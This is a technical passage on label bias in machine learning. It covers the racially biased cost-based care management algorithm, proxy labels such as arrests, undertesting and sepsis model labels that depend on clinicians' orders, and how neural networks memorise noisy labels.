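The developers left race out of the inputs. The algorithm used age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed past costs, and several of these reflect how much care a person has been getting.

Two patients with the same heart failure and diabetes can have different health care costs. One might see a cardiologist regularly and have a planned operation, at a total cost of $14,000, while the other can't easily get time off work and sees a doctor twice, at a total cost of $5,000. Past spending predicts future spending, so a model trained on cost gives the second patient a lower score. If such barriers are more common among Black patients, their scores will be lower on average for the same illness, even if the model doesn't use race as an input.

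Access to care affects both last year's claims and next year's costs, so it is a shared cause, like contact with care in the earlier diagram. The calibration figures suggest that the features captured almost all of the racial difference in spending. If they had missed it, the algorithm would have overestimated Black patients' costs, but it slightly underestimated them.

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have stopped using tools that take race as an input. That change could not have helped in this case, because race was not an input.

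### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, again without race, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost. The second predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest, among patients not used for training.

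| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected patients. It also made the model worse at predicting total cost, and the selected patients accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues treat this as a modest loss, though it is about a quarter of the spending that the cost model had captured. For avoidable costs, the loss was only half a percentage point.

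The last comparison matters for the best defence of the original label, which is that cost was a legitimate target. Health systems run these programmes partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. If saving money is the whole aim, then spending is not a noisy label for anything. But the programmes save money by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A manager who cared only about savings should therefore want the patients with high avoidable costs, and the total-cost model found fewer of those than the avoidable-cost model did. On this evidence total cost was a poor proxy for savings as well as for health. (None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme, which is what a health system ideally wants to know.)

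Optum, the company behind the algorithm, offered a second defence. Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that the company called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than cost to select patients. The hospital's enrolment records allow a partial test of this claim. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Selecting the patients with the most predicted conditions within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. So at this hospital the doctors' extra information did little to offset the bias in the label, although other hospitals may have used the score differently.

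The company also repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the features and the training method but replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Some of this reduction is to be expected, because the new label includes health, which the test also measures. But since only the label changed, the reduction still shows how much of the gap came from it.

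### Whether diagnoses are a better label

The chronic-condition label also has a weakness, because it counts only diagnosed conditions. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that a recorded diagnosis can reflect a clinician's judgement or a shortage of resources.

In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) describe a diabetes risk model they trained on a US health survey. The survey asks people whether a doctor has ever told them they have diabetes, and also tests their blood. The label combined the answer with the test result. A label based on the answer alone could have led the model to underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care.

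This objection does not justify using the cost label. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile is wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Blood pressure and laboratory results, which do not rely on diagnosis codes, also support the finding, although they exist only for patients who were examined. The objection does mean that a model trained on diagnosed conditions probably still ranks some underserved patients too low. Estimating by how much requires an outcome measured in everyone, whether or not they sought care.

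### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model every available feature can be a mistake when the label is a proxy. Including every feature is the usual advice when nobody has a better label to train on, as is often the case, because useful features should improve the model's predictions and a good algorithm will ignore useless ones.

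Write Y for the true outcome and Y′ for the proxy. X stands for the features already in the model, and Z for a feature that one might add. The simple model predicts the average of Y′ among people with the same X, and the full model predicts the average of Y′ among people with the same X and Z. Both have enough data to get these averages right. The theorem compares their mean squared errors *for the true outcome*:

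error of full model − error of simple model = V − 2C.

V is the amount by which adding Z reduces the unexplained variance in the proxy. C is the covariance between the full model's prediction and the true outcome among people with the same X, averaged over X. C is positive if, on average, adding Z raises predictions for people whose true outcomes are higher than those of others with the same X.

V is never negative, so adding features never makes the proxy harder to predict. But if C is zero or negative, and Z changes the predictions at all, the full model is worse at predicting the true outcome. So a single feature with a linear effect is better left out if, among people with the same X, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs.

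The rule is sufficient but not necessary, because the full model is also worse when C is positive but less than half of V. Let c be the weight that the feature gets in predicting the proxy, and b the weight it should have for the true outcome. Including the feature changes the error by an amount proportional to c(c − 2b). If c is positive, the error increases whenever b is less than half of c. A feature whose weight has the correct sign can therefore still make predictions worse, if that weight is more than twice what it should be.

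Random errors do not cause this problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) consider a proxy equal to the true outcome plus noise that is independent of all the features. The noise shifts every prediction by the same amount, so b equals c and extra features help. Class-dependent noise in a yes/no label does not cause the problem either. The equation for q(x) shows that this noise multiplies every difference in risk by s − f, which is at most one, so the differences are never larger for the proxy than for the true label. Extra features do harm only if the errors depend on the features, as they do when spending depends on access to care.

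### Arrests as a proxy for offending

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whether to detain someone before trial. The outcome of interest is whether the person will commit another offence, but the data show only whether the police arrest them again. Suppose a model already uses a person's past arrests, and its developers are considering adding the person's neighbourhood. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reason as follows:

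1. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where there are more police.
2. Heavier policing makes an arrest more likely for any given offence, so the person in the heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences to build up the same record.
3. Past behaviour predicts future behaviour, so that person will probably also commit fewer offences in future.
4. The police are nevertheless more likely to arrest that person again, because the neighbourhood is still heavily policed.

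A model trained on arrests therefore raises the score of the person in the heavily policed area, when it should lower it.

The paper turns this into a model in which every variable has a mean of zero and a variance of one. Neighbourhood and behaviour each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and the link between past and future behaviour is also 0.4. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the model trained on arrests gives neighbourhood a weight of +0.37, while the best predictor of behaviour would give it −0.08. Adding neighbourhood reduces the mean squared error for future arrests from 0.95 to 0.84. For future behaviour, it raises the error from 0.98 to 1.14, which is worse than the 1.00 from giving everyone the same average score. The correlation between the score and future behaviour falls from 0.16 to 0.03.

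In this model, leaving neighbourhood out can improve predictions even when neighbourhood has a fairly strong effect on behaviour, at least with these values for the other links. It gives a smaller squared error until the effect reaches about 0.38, and a better ranking until it reaches about 0.28. The two correlations have opposite signs only while the effect is below about 0.09.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. The records showed who was rearrested but not who reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. If people arrested in high-policing areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, a model using age and past arrests did better than one that also used whether the arrest was in such an area. If they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, the model that included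 area did better. The simulations show how much the choice of model depends on the assumption about reoffending, but not which assumption is true.

### The same test on health costs

Care management at least has a measure of the outcome to test against. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future medical costs. The full model used 150 predictors covering current health, past costs and demographics, including race. The simple model used 128, all describing current health. The researchers then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the next year.

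At every programme size, the simple model found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients. Both models learned from the same cost label, so the improvement came entirely from removing features. The most likely reason is the removal of past costs, which reflect how much care a patient received as well as how sick the patient was. But the researchers removed past costs and demographics together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

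The data were also synthetic. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish real patient records, so they released artificial ones that imitate the statistical relationships in the originals. The result is a useful demonstration on data resembling one hospital's patients, but not an independent replication. The theorem also does not apply directly. A squared error cannot sensibly compare dollars with a number of diseases, so the evidence is that the same pattern appeared in the ranking.

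### Checking the condition without a full set of true labels

The theorem is hard to apply in practice because half of its condition involves the true outcome. Anyone with the training data can calculate how a feature relates to the proxy. But as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues acknowledge, claims about how the feature relates to the true outcome usually rest on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. They mainly suggest obtaining the true label for a subset of people, which may be too small to train a model but still large enough to decide which features to use.

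The arrest model gives a sense of how small the sample could be. If researchers could learn the true behaviour of a random sample of people, they would need about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of showing that neighbourhood's proper weight is below zero. They would need only about 130 to have the same chance of showing that it is below half its weight in the arrest model, which is enough to justify leaving neighbourhood out. The second sample can be smaller because the true weight of −0.08 is close to zero but far from half of the arrest model's +0.37.

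Such a sample is unlikely to exist for crime, because much offending goes unnoticed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend simulating the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions, as they did with the county's records. If the answer changes within that range, the theorem identifies the information needed but does not provide it. Getting a sample is easier in health, because a clinic can examine some patients.

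### What changed after 2019

The replacement index showed in 2019 that a better label was feasible, and the company began working with the researchers on a new version. It is less clear how far the rest of the industry followed. Obermeyer (2024) said in written testimony to the US Senate's finance committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that many developers still described cost predictors as predictors of health needs. He said the problem also affects poorer and rural patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need. Coots and colleagues likewise call cost prediction a common strategy for choosing patients, but they cite the 2019 study itself as their source. Neither source gives the number of health systems that have changed their label.

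Researchers have also looked for ways to detect a bad label before training a model on it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied a metric called AEq to the care management data. Among patients at high predicted risk, AEq differed clearly between Black and White patients when cost defined the risk, but showed no significant difference when chronic conditions did. Among lower-risk patients, AEq differed by race in every comparison, so these results support using chronic conditions rather than cost as the label, but do not show that it is free of racial bias.

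US regulation now covers some of these tools. A 2024 federal rule bans discrimination in the use of "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, these include tools for assessing a patient's health or eligibility for care. A court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but HHS, the US health department, said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination.

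Obermeyer proposed a more specific requirement for public health programmes that pay for such algorithms. Developers would have to state which variable their algorithm predicts, and an evaluator would test the algorithm's accuracy on independent data, overall and in each protected group. A company could still sell a cost predictor but could not call it a measure of need.

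## Untested patients labelled healthy, and sepsis models that follow the clinician

For many diseases, a patient's record shows the disease only after a test. If nobody orders the test, the record holds no result, and many developers label the patient negative when they train a model.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, explain why untested patients are labelled healthy. Paying clinicians to read every chart costs too much. Training only on tested patients avoids guessing labels, but it can discard most of the data, and the resulting model may work only for the kind of patient doctors already test, while a hospital usually wants a risk score for everyone. Some conditions are also defined partly by testing. Common definitions of sepsis, for example, require a culture order, so a patient without one cannot count as a case.

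This convention sets the false positive rate in the equation for q(x) to zero if the test is accurate. If doctors also test sick and healthy patients with the same features equally often, the recording propensity s(x) is the probability of being tested, and recorded risk is true risk multiplied by that probability.

### Unequal testing and undertesting

Chang and colleagues use five variables: the patient's group (such as race, sex or hospital), the features, whether a doctor ordered the test, whether the patient has the condition, and the recorded result. The group and the features both influence the decision to test. The recorded result is positive only if the patient has the condition and a doctor tested for it.

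They distinguish *unequal testing*, which they call disparate censorship, from *undertesting*. Unequal testing means that the overall testing rate differs between groups. Undertesting means that doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. Either can occur without the other. Suppose that each group has 1,000 patients, and that 40% of high-risk patients and 5% of low-risk patients have a disease.

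| | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients | Overall testing rate | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, same standard as B | 600, of whom 80% tested | 400, of whom 20% tested | 56% | 64 of 260 |
| Group B | 200, of whom 80% tested | 800, of whom 20% tested | 32% | 48 of 120 |
| Group A, stricter standard | 600, of whom 40% tested | 400, of whom 20% tested | 32% | 160 of 260 |

When doctors apply the same standard to both groups, they test group A much more often because its patients are sicker. When they apply a stricter standard to A's high-risk patients, the two groups' overall testing rates match exactly, but the records miss 160 of A's 260 cases. An audit of testing rates would therefore miss this harm, and would flag the first situation even though it is harmless.

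### When a gap between groups appears

Chang and colleagues ask when these missing tests make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. They measure the gap in two ways. The first compares the AUROC within each group. The second compares how often the model ranks a sick patient from group A above a healthy patient from group B with how often it ranks a sick patient from group B above a healthy patient from group A.

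If the two groups have the same distribution of features, and the same risk for any given features, a model that does not receive the group as an input performs equally on both, even if doctors undertest one of them. The features do not distinguish the groups, so the missed cases in one group lower the predictions for everyone. The model can still perform poorly on both groups. Chang and colleagues think such identical groups are unlikely in practice.

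In their second setting, patients with the same features have the same risk, but one group has more high-risk features. A gap can appear if doctors undertest the higher-risk group, but not if they undertest the lower-risk one. The proof uses the ranking conditions from Menon and colleagues, which require that the chance of missing a case never rises with risk. As risk rises, the higher-risk group makes up a growing share of patients, so undertesting that group can make the chance of a missed case rise too. The proof also assumes that the features determine exactly who is sick, and that doctors test everyone above a risk threshold and a few people below it.

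In the third setting, both groups have the same distribution of features, but the same features carry different risks in each group. For instance, heart attacks can present differently in women and men. If doctors look for the right symptoms in each group but require too high a risk before testing, the sickest patients still get tested first, so a gap need not appear. But if doctors judge women by men's symptoms, they miss cases at all levels of risk, and a gap can appear.

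Chang and colleagues tested this on simulated patients with ten features, training each model on 2,000 patients and repeating every simulation 100 times. In the second setting, with every case recorded, the AUROC was 0.98 in the lower-risk group and 0.99 in the higher-risk group. When the higher-risk group was undertested most heavily, 68% of its patients were labelled wrongly, the AUROCs fell to 0.85 and 0.90, and the gap on mixed pairs grew from 4 percentage points to 17. Undertesting the lower-risk group just as strictly lowered the AUROCs only to 0.97 and 0.98 and widened the gap only to 6 points. One reason for the smaller effect is that few people in the lower-risk group were sick, so missing nearly all of its cases made only 26% of its labels wrong.

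The model had a worse AUROC (0.85) on the group that doctors had tested fully. It applied one rule to both groups and had learned that rule partly from the other group's missed cases. We therefore can't tell from a gap in performance which group's labels are wrong.

In the third setting, the largest simulated difference in how four of the features affected risk produced an AUROC gap of 13 points even with every case recorded. Heavy undertesting of one group increased the gap to 27 points, and it produced a 14-point gap even when the groups did not differ at all. The models could evidently tell the groups apart, so identical groups were not protected as they are in the first setting. The theory still predicts no gap between identical groups with unlimited data, but 2,000 patients were too few to eliminate it.

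### Testing rates in a real hospital

Chang and colleagues looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital, by comparing 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients. Doctors ordered a full blood count in 73.7% of the White patients' admissions and 68.2% of the Black patients'. For a basic metabolic panel, which can reveal kidney injury, the rates were 71.3% and 63.7%. For blood cultures they were 15.2% and 13.0%, and for arterial blood gases 13.8% and 10.4%. The difference was statistically significant for seven of the nine tests compared, and Black patients received all seven less often. The exceptions were troponin T, used to diagnose heart attacks, and D-dimer, used to look for blood clots.

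These figures show that patients were tested unequally, but not that any were undertested, because the comparison did not adjust for how ill they were, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. A difference of two points in blood cultures could reflect worse care or a different mix of reasons for coming to hospital.

### Whether models make undertesting worse

If doctors use a model's scores to decide whom to test, the label errors could reinforce themselves. A model trained on an undertested group's records gives that group low scores, and doctors who trust the scores test the group even less. The next model is then trained on the records that result.

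How much this error grows depends on how doctors respond to the model's predictions. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test 80% of one group and 40% of the other. The recorded rates are 8% and 4%. If doctors then test in proportion to predicted risk, the second group still gets half as many tests, and the error persists without growing. But if they test everyone with a predicted risk above 5% and only a fifth of the rest, the recorded rates become 10% and 2%.

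Chang and colleagues warn of this loop but do not observe it in any hospital. The nearest evidence from a deployed system comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study covered four US health systems with live alerts from a model made by Epic, a hospital records software company. The alerts could have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, both of which the sepsis label requires, but the share of patients with a sepsis label stayed close to its historical level.

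This is only weak evidence against a loop. All four systems had already been using alerts from an older Epic model, so the comparison period also had alerts. An unchanged total could also hide extra labels among patients with high scores and missing labels among patients with low ones. Each system had tuned the updated model on its own past records. If those records date from the years of the older alerts, the older model's effects on doctors had already influenced the labels used to train the updated model.

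### Inferring the missing results

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, try to avoid both of the usual options, which are to call untested patients healthy or to discard them. They treat the true label of an untested patient as a latent variable and infer it by expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between guessing the hidden values and refitting the model to the guesses:

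1. Train a risk model on the tested patients only.
2. Train a separate model on everyone, to predict from the features and the group who gets tested. This model then stays fixed.
3. Label each tested patient with the test result, and each untested patient with the risk model's current prediction, such as 0.3.
4. Retrain the risk model on these labels, adding a penalty for predicting a high risk in untested patients who were likely to get a test.
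5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

For an untested patient with current label Q, testing probability t and new prediction y, step 4 minimises

−Q log y − (1 − Q) log(1 − y) − Q log(1 − ty).

The first two terms are the usual loss, which is lowest when y equals Q, and the third is the penalty. For a patient with a current label of 30%, considered alone, one round of retraining would lower the prediction to about 29% if the chance of a test was 20%, and to about 24% if it was 80%. Counting untested patients as healthy makes risk look too low where tests are rare, and the penalty is meant to offset this by lowering predictions where tests are common.

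The scores are meant for ranking patients and are not probabilities. The method counts each positive test twice, so if everyone were tested and 10% were positive, the loss would be lowest at a score of 18%.

The method assumes that tests are accurate and that, among patients with the same features, the group affects who gets tested but not who is sick. It also assumes that tested and untested patients with the same features are equally likely to be sick. This last assumption is the most doubtful in a hospital. A doctor may order a test because a patient looks grey and confused, which the structured record may not show. Tested patients are then more likely to be sick than untested patients with the same record, and step 3 gives the untested patients labels that are too high.

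Chang and Wiens point out that if the assumption does hold, training only on tested patients gives the right answer with unlimited data. Their method can therefore help only when data are limited, especially when few patients of a certain kind get tested.

Chang and Wiens's simulations fit this. In the main example, doctors tested a quarter of the patients, and tested the healthier group twice as often as the sicker one. Across simulations that varied the relationship between features and disease, the median AUROC was 0.657 when untested patients were counted as negative, 0.787 with Chang and Wiens's method, and 0.815 when the model was trained on tested patients alone. But in the worst case, the tested-only model fell to 0.623, while their method fell to 0.768. Their method also had a slightly smaller median gap between the two groups than any alternative. When doctors tested most patients,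 the tested-only model was good enough, and when they tested very few, every method left large gaps.

Chang and Wiens then used 5,301 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston records. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so the sepsis labels were nearly complete. The researchers hid some of these labels according to simulated testing policies. In the main example, their method had a median AUROC of 0.620, higher than the tested-only model's and close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels. Three of the eight alternatives had a smaller gap between Black and White patients than their method did, though one of the three ranked patients worse than chance. The result is encouraging, but the simulated policies depended only on recorded information, so the experiment could not show what happens when doctors act on unrecorded information.

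No method of this kind can do much for patients who are almost never tested. As t approaches zero, the penalty disappears and retraining leaves the guess from step 3, which is an extrapolation from other patients, unchanged. If a hospital never takes cultures from patients without a fever, its recorded infection rate among them is zero whatever the true rate is, so the true rate can't be identified without a further assumption. Reweighting the tested patients, a common alternative, has the same problem at higher values of t. A tested patient who had a 1% chance of being tested counts as 100 patients, so a few results can strongly affect the whole model.

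### How clinical suspicion enters sepsis models

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. It kills quickly and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a model that detects it before the staff do. The widely used Sepsis-3 definition counts a patient as a case when the patient shows signs of organ damage and has a suspected infection. In hospital records, an infection counts as suspected if a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics at about the same time.

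So the doctor's suspicion is part of the label, and also part of the features, because the model's input includes the doctor's orders. For example, a doctor might suspect sepsis at 2:00 and order cultures and antibiotics, with laboratory results completing the definition at 3:00. The usual scoring would count a model's alert at 2:30 as predicting sepsis half an hour early, even though the doctor had already begun treatment.

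In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much this matters for Epic's original sepsis model. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model, which used antibiotics as a predictor. They examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a blood lactate test (used to judge how severe sepsis is) before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

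The researchers took the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) | 0.55 |
| Before an order for blood cultures | 0.53 |
| Before the first diagnostic order (lactate or blood culture) | 0.49 |
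| Before any of these orders | 0.47 |

At the last cut-off, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Of the patients it flagged, 5% had sepsis, about the same rate as among all patients, and it flagged one in five sepsis cases.

Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurs because an earlier cut-off, besides removing doctor's orders, leaves less information of every other kind. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so about 0.06 of Epic's drop may reflect its model's reliance on what doctors had done.

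Using each patient's highest score also probably understates the model's performance at the early cut-offs. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within five hours, whereas a patient without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours and had many more chances to reach a high score. The same method overstates performance when it includes scores up to discharge, because patients with sepsis stayed about three times as long as the others.

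Even so, the original model performed poorly by more ordinary tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, while Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. In the model's defence, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published on its benefits for patients. One before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital once alerts began. But it identified sepsis from billing codes, and Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, note that greater awareness may have led staff to detect milder cases. Detecting more of these would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if the alerts saved no one.

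### The updated model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train or tune on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits across four health systems. Its AUROC before patients met the definition of sepsis ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. The original model, run silently on the same patients, did worse at every site.

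Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. Staff could not see the scores, so the model could not influence their orders. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition behind US hospital quality reports, and 0.85 for the one used in public health surveillance. Using only scores made before an order for cultures or antibiotics changed little under any definition, but using only those made before the first lactate order cut the AUROC for Sepsis-3 to 0.75. This drop is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the model did not deteriorate significantly before doctors recognised sepsis. Doctors often order lactate first when they suspect sepsis, so the model may still depend on their suspicion. The lactate restriction may also have changed the mix of patients, since it raised a measure of precision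 from 0.24 to 0.38.

On balance, the second version is better and seems to rely less on doctors' orders. The improvement is smaller than comparing 0.62 with 0.90 suggests, because Kamran and colleagues studied only admitted patients. In the Massachusetts study, two thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. False alarms also remain common. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases in the study by Wong and colleagues, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

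Moving the cut-off earlier removes the doctor's suspicion from the features but leaves it in the label. Under Sepsis-3, a patient whose infection nobody suspects is labelled healthy, so flagging that patient counts as a false positive. A model can therefore score well by predicting which patients doctors will suspect of having an infection.

The label is also late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the four health systems, the second version's alerts came a median of 2 to 10 hours before that point, so some alerts that count as early would have come after these clinicians had started treatment. To find out whether a model can detect sepsis that doctors miss,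 physicians would have to review, or laboratories would have to test, a sample of patients whom nobody suspected of having it.

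## What neural networks memorise from mislabelled images

Researchers usually study how neural networks respond to wrong labels using standard collections of photographs. These have nearly correct labels that researchers can corrupt on purpose, whereas hospitals rarely have true labels to compare with their records. A network can fit a wrong label by memorising the answer for one image or by learning a rule that gives the wrong answer for a whole kind of image. The best-known training methods for noisy labels guard against memorisation, but some of them make the second problem worse.

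### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a random label from the ten classes, so the images held no information about the labels. A network with 1.6 million adjustable weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. It also reached 100% when trained with the correct labels, so high training accuracy is no evidence that the labels are right. On test images, the network scored 9.8% after training on random labels, about the same as guessing, and 85.8% after training on the correct ones.

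The result also held on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels and scored 0.1% on the test images. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples described by d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the network they trained on it.

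*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it was surprising that these networks made almost no training errors on random labels. In the classical account, a model does well on new data because it is too simple to fit noise, so it should make many training errors when the labels are random.

Regularisation, which discourages overly complicated fits, did not prevent this either. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on large weights and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of the random labels, although one smaller network failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 once they added the weight penalty. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted every training label at every noise level. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so a network can evidently store wrong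 labels and still learn from the correct ones.

### Regular patterns before exceptions

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks learn real and random data in the same way. They trained 100 networks from different random starting points for one pass through the data, and recorded which of 1,000 examples each network got right. Nearly all the networks got certain real examples right and certain others wrong, because real examples share patterns that almost any network finds quickly. The examples differed much less in difficulty when the data was random.

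They then randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels and tracked accuracy through training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. During this fitting, the network's decision boundaries also became more intricate, so imperceptible changes could alter the predicted class of more and more images. Dropout slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. This is compatible with the earlier result, because slowing memorisation does not make it impossible.

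The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives a likely reason for the order. Each training example changes the weights by a small step. Steps from images that share a pattern and a label add up, while steps from random wrong labels point in different directions and largely cancel out.

The logarithmic loss makes this precise. For a group of n nearly identical images, the combined push on the predicted probability of a class is proportional to

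n × (share of the group recorded as that class − current prediction).

The prediction for the group therefore moves towards the recorded share, q(x), and the push then disappears. To fit the remaining labels one by one, the network has to use details that distinguish each image from its neighbours. This takes longer because each detail matters for only one example.

### Methods that use the order of learning

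*Early stopping* is the simplest method. The developer sets some labelled images aside, measures accuracy on them after each pass through the training data, and keeps the version of the network that scored highest.

Early stopping works very well under uniform noise. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, trained networks on about 90,000 images of colorectal cancer tissue in nine classes, with uniform noise at a rate of 50%. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 52.3% at the end of training, but 93.0% for the version that early stopping would have kept. The labels used to choose that version were also noisy, but this did little harm because uniform noise lowers every version's score without changing their expected order, as the formula from Diochnos predicts.

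The second method is to *keep low-loss examples*. An example's loss measures how much the network's prediction disagrees with the recorded label. A few passes into training, a mislabelled image tends to have a high loss, because its label contradicts a pattern the network has already learned. Training only on low-loss examples should therefore leave out most of the wrong labels. But a network that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes, because training on a wrong label lowers that example's loss and makes the network more likely to select it again.

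Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, try to break this loop with two networks that start from different random weights. For each batch of 128 images:

1. Each network calculates its loss on every image.
2. Each network selects the fraction R of images with the lowest losses.
3. Each network trains on the images that the other one selected.

In the T-th pass through the data, each network selects a fraction R = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1) of the images, where τ is the noise rate. With 45% noise, R is 95.5% in the first pass and 55% from the tenth pass onwards. R starts high because the networks memorise little early in training, and falls before memorisation sets in. The method needs a value for τ, which its users rarely know.

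Han and colleagues tested Co-teaching on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after changing 45% of each digit's labels to one particular other digit. Test accuracy was 56.5% with ordinary training, 80.9% with a method that selects low-loss examples for a single network, and 87.6% with Co-teaching, which uses two networks. With 50% uniform noise, the accuracies were 66.1%, 90.1% and 91.3%. Most of the gain came from selecting examples, and the second network added less.

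The comparison also included a noise model, which estimates how often each class is mislabelled as each other class and corrects for those errors. At 20% uniform noise it scored 98.8%, better than Co-teaching's 97.3%. With the 45% paired errors it scored 0.2%, far below chance, presumably because its estimates had mixed up the true and wrong digits.

A third method, DivideMix, sorts the examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group by fitting two bell curves to the losses. It discards the labels in the high-loss group but keeps the images, and trains on them with the network's predictions as labels.

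### Why these methods can keep a regular error

Suppose a ten-class dataset contains 1,000 very similar photographs of dogs at dusk. In one version, 40% of their labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes. In another, annotators mistake 60% of the dogs for cats and label the rest correctly. Once a network has learned the pattern but not yet memorised individual images, the probability it gives each label matches that label's share of the photographs. The loss on each label is then minus the natural logarithm of its share.

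| | Share labelled "dog" | Share with each wrong label | Loss on a correct label | Loss on a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 60% | 4.4% | 0.51 | 3.11 |
| Dogs mistaken for cats | 40% | 60% | 0.92 | 0.51 |

Keeping only low-loss examples removes wrong labels when the errors are isolated, but removes correct labels when the errors follow a regular pattern. Co-teaching does not solve this, because its two networks fit different isolated errors but learn the same regular pattern.

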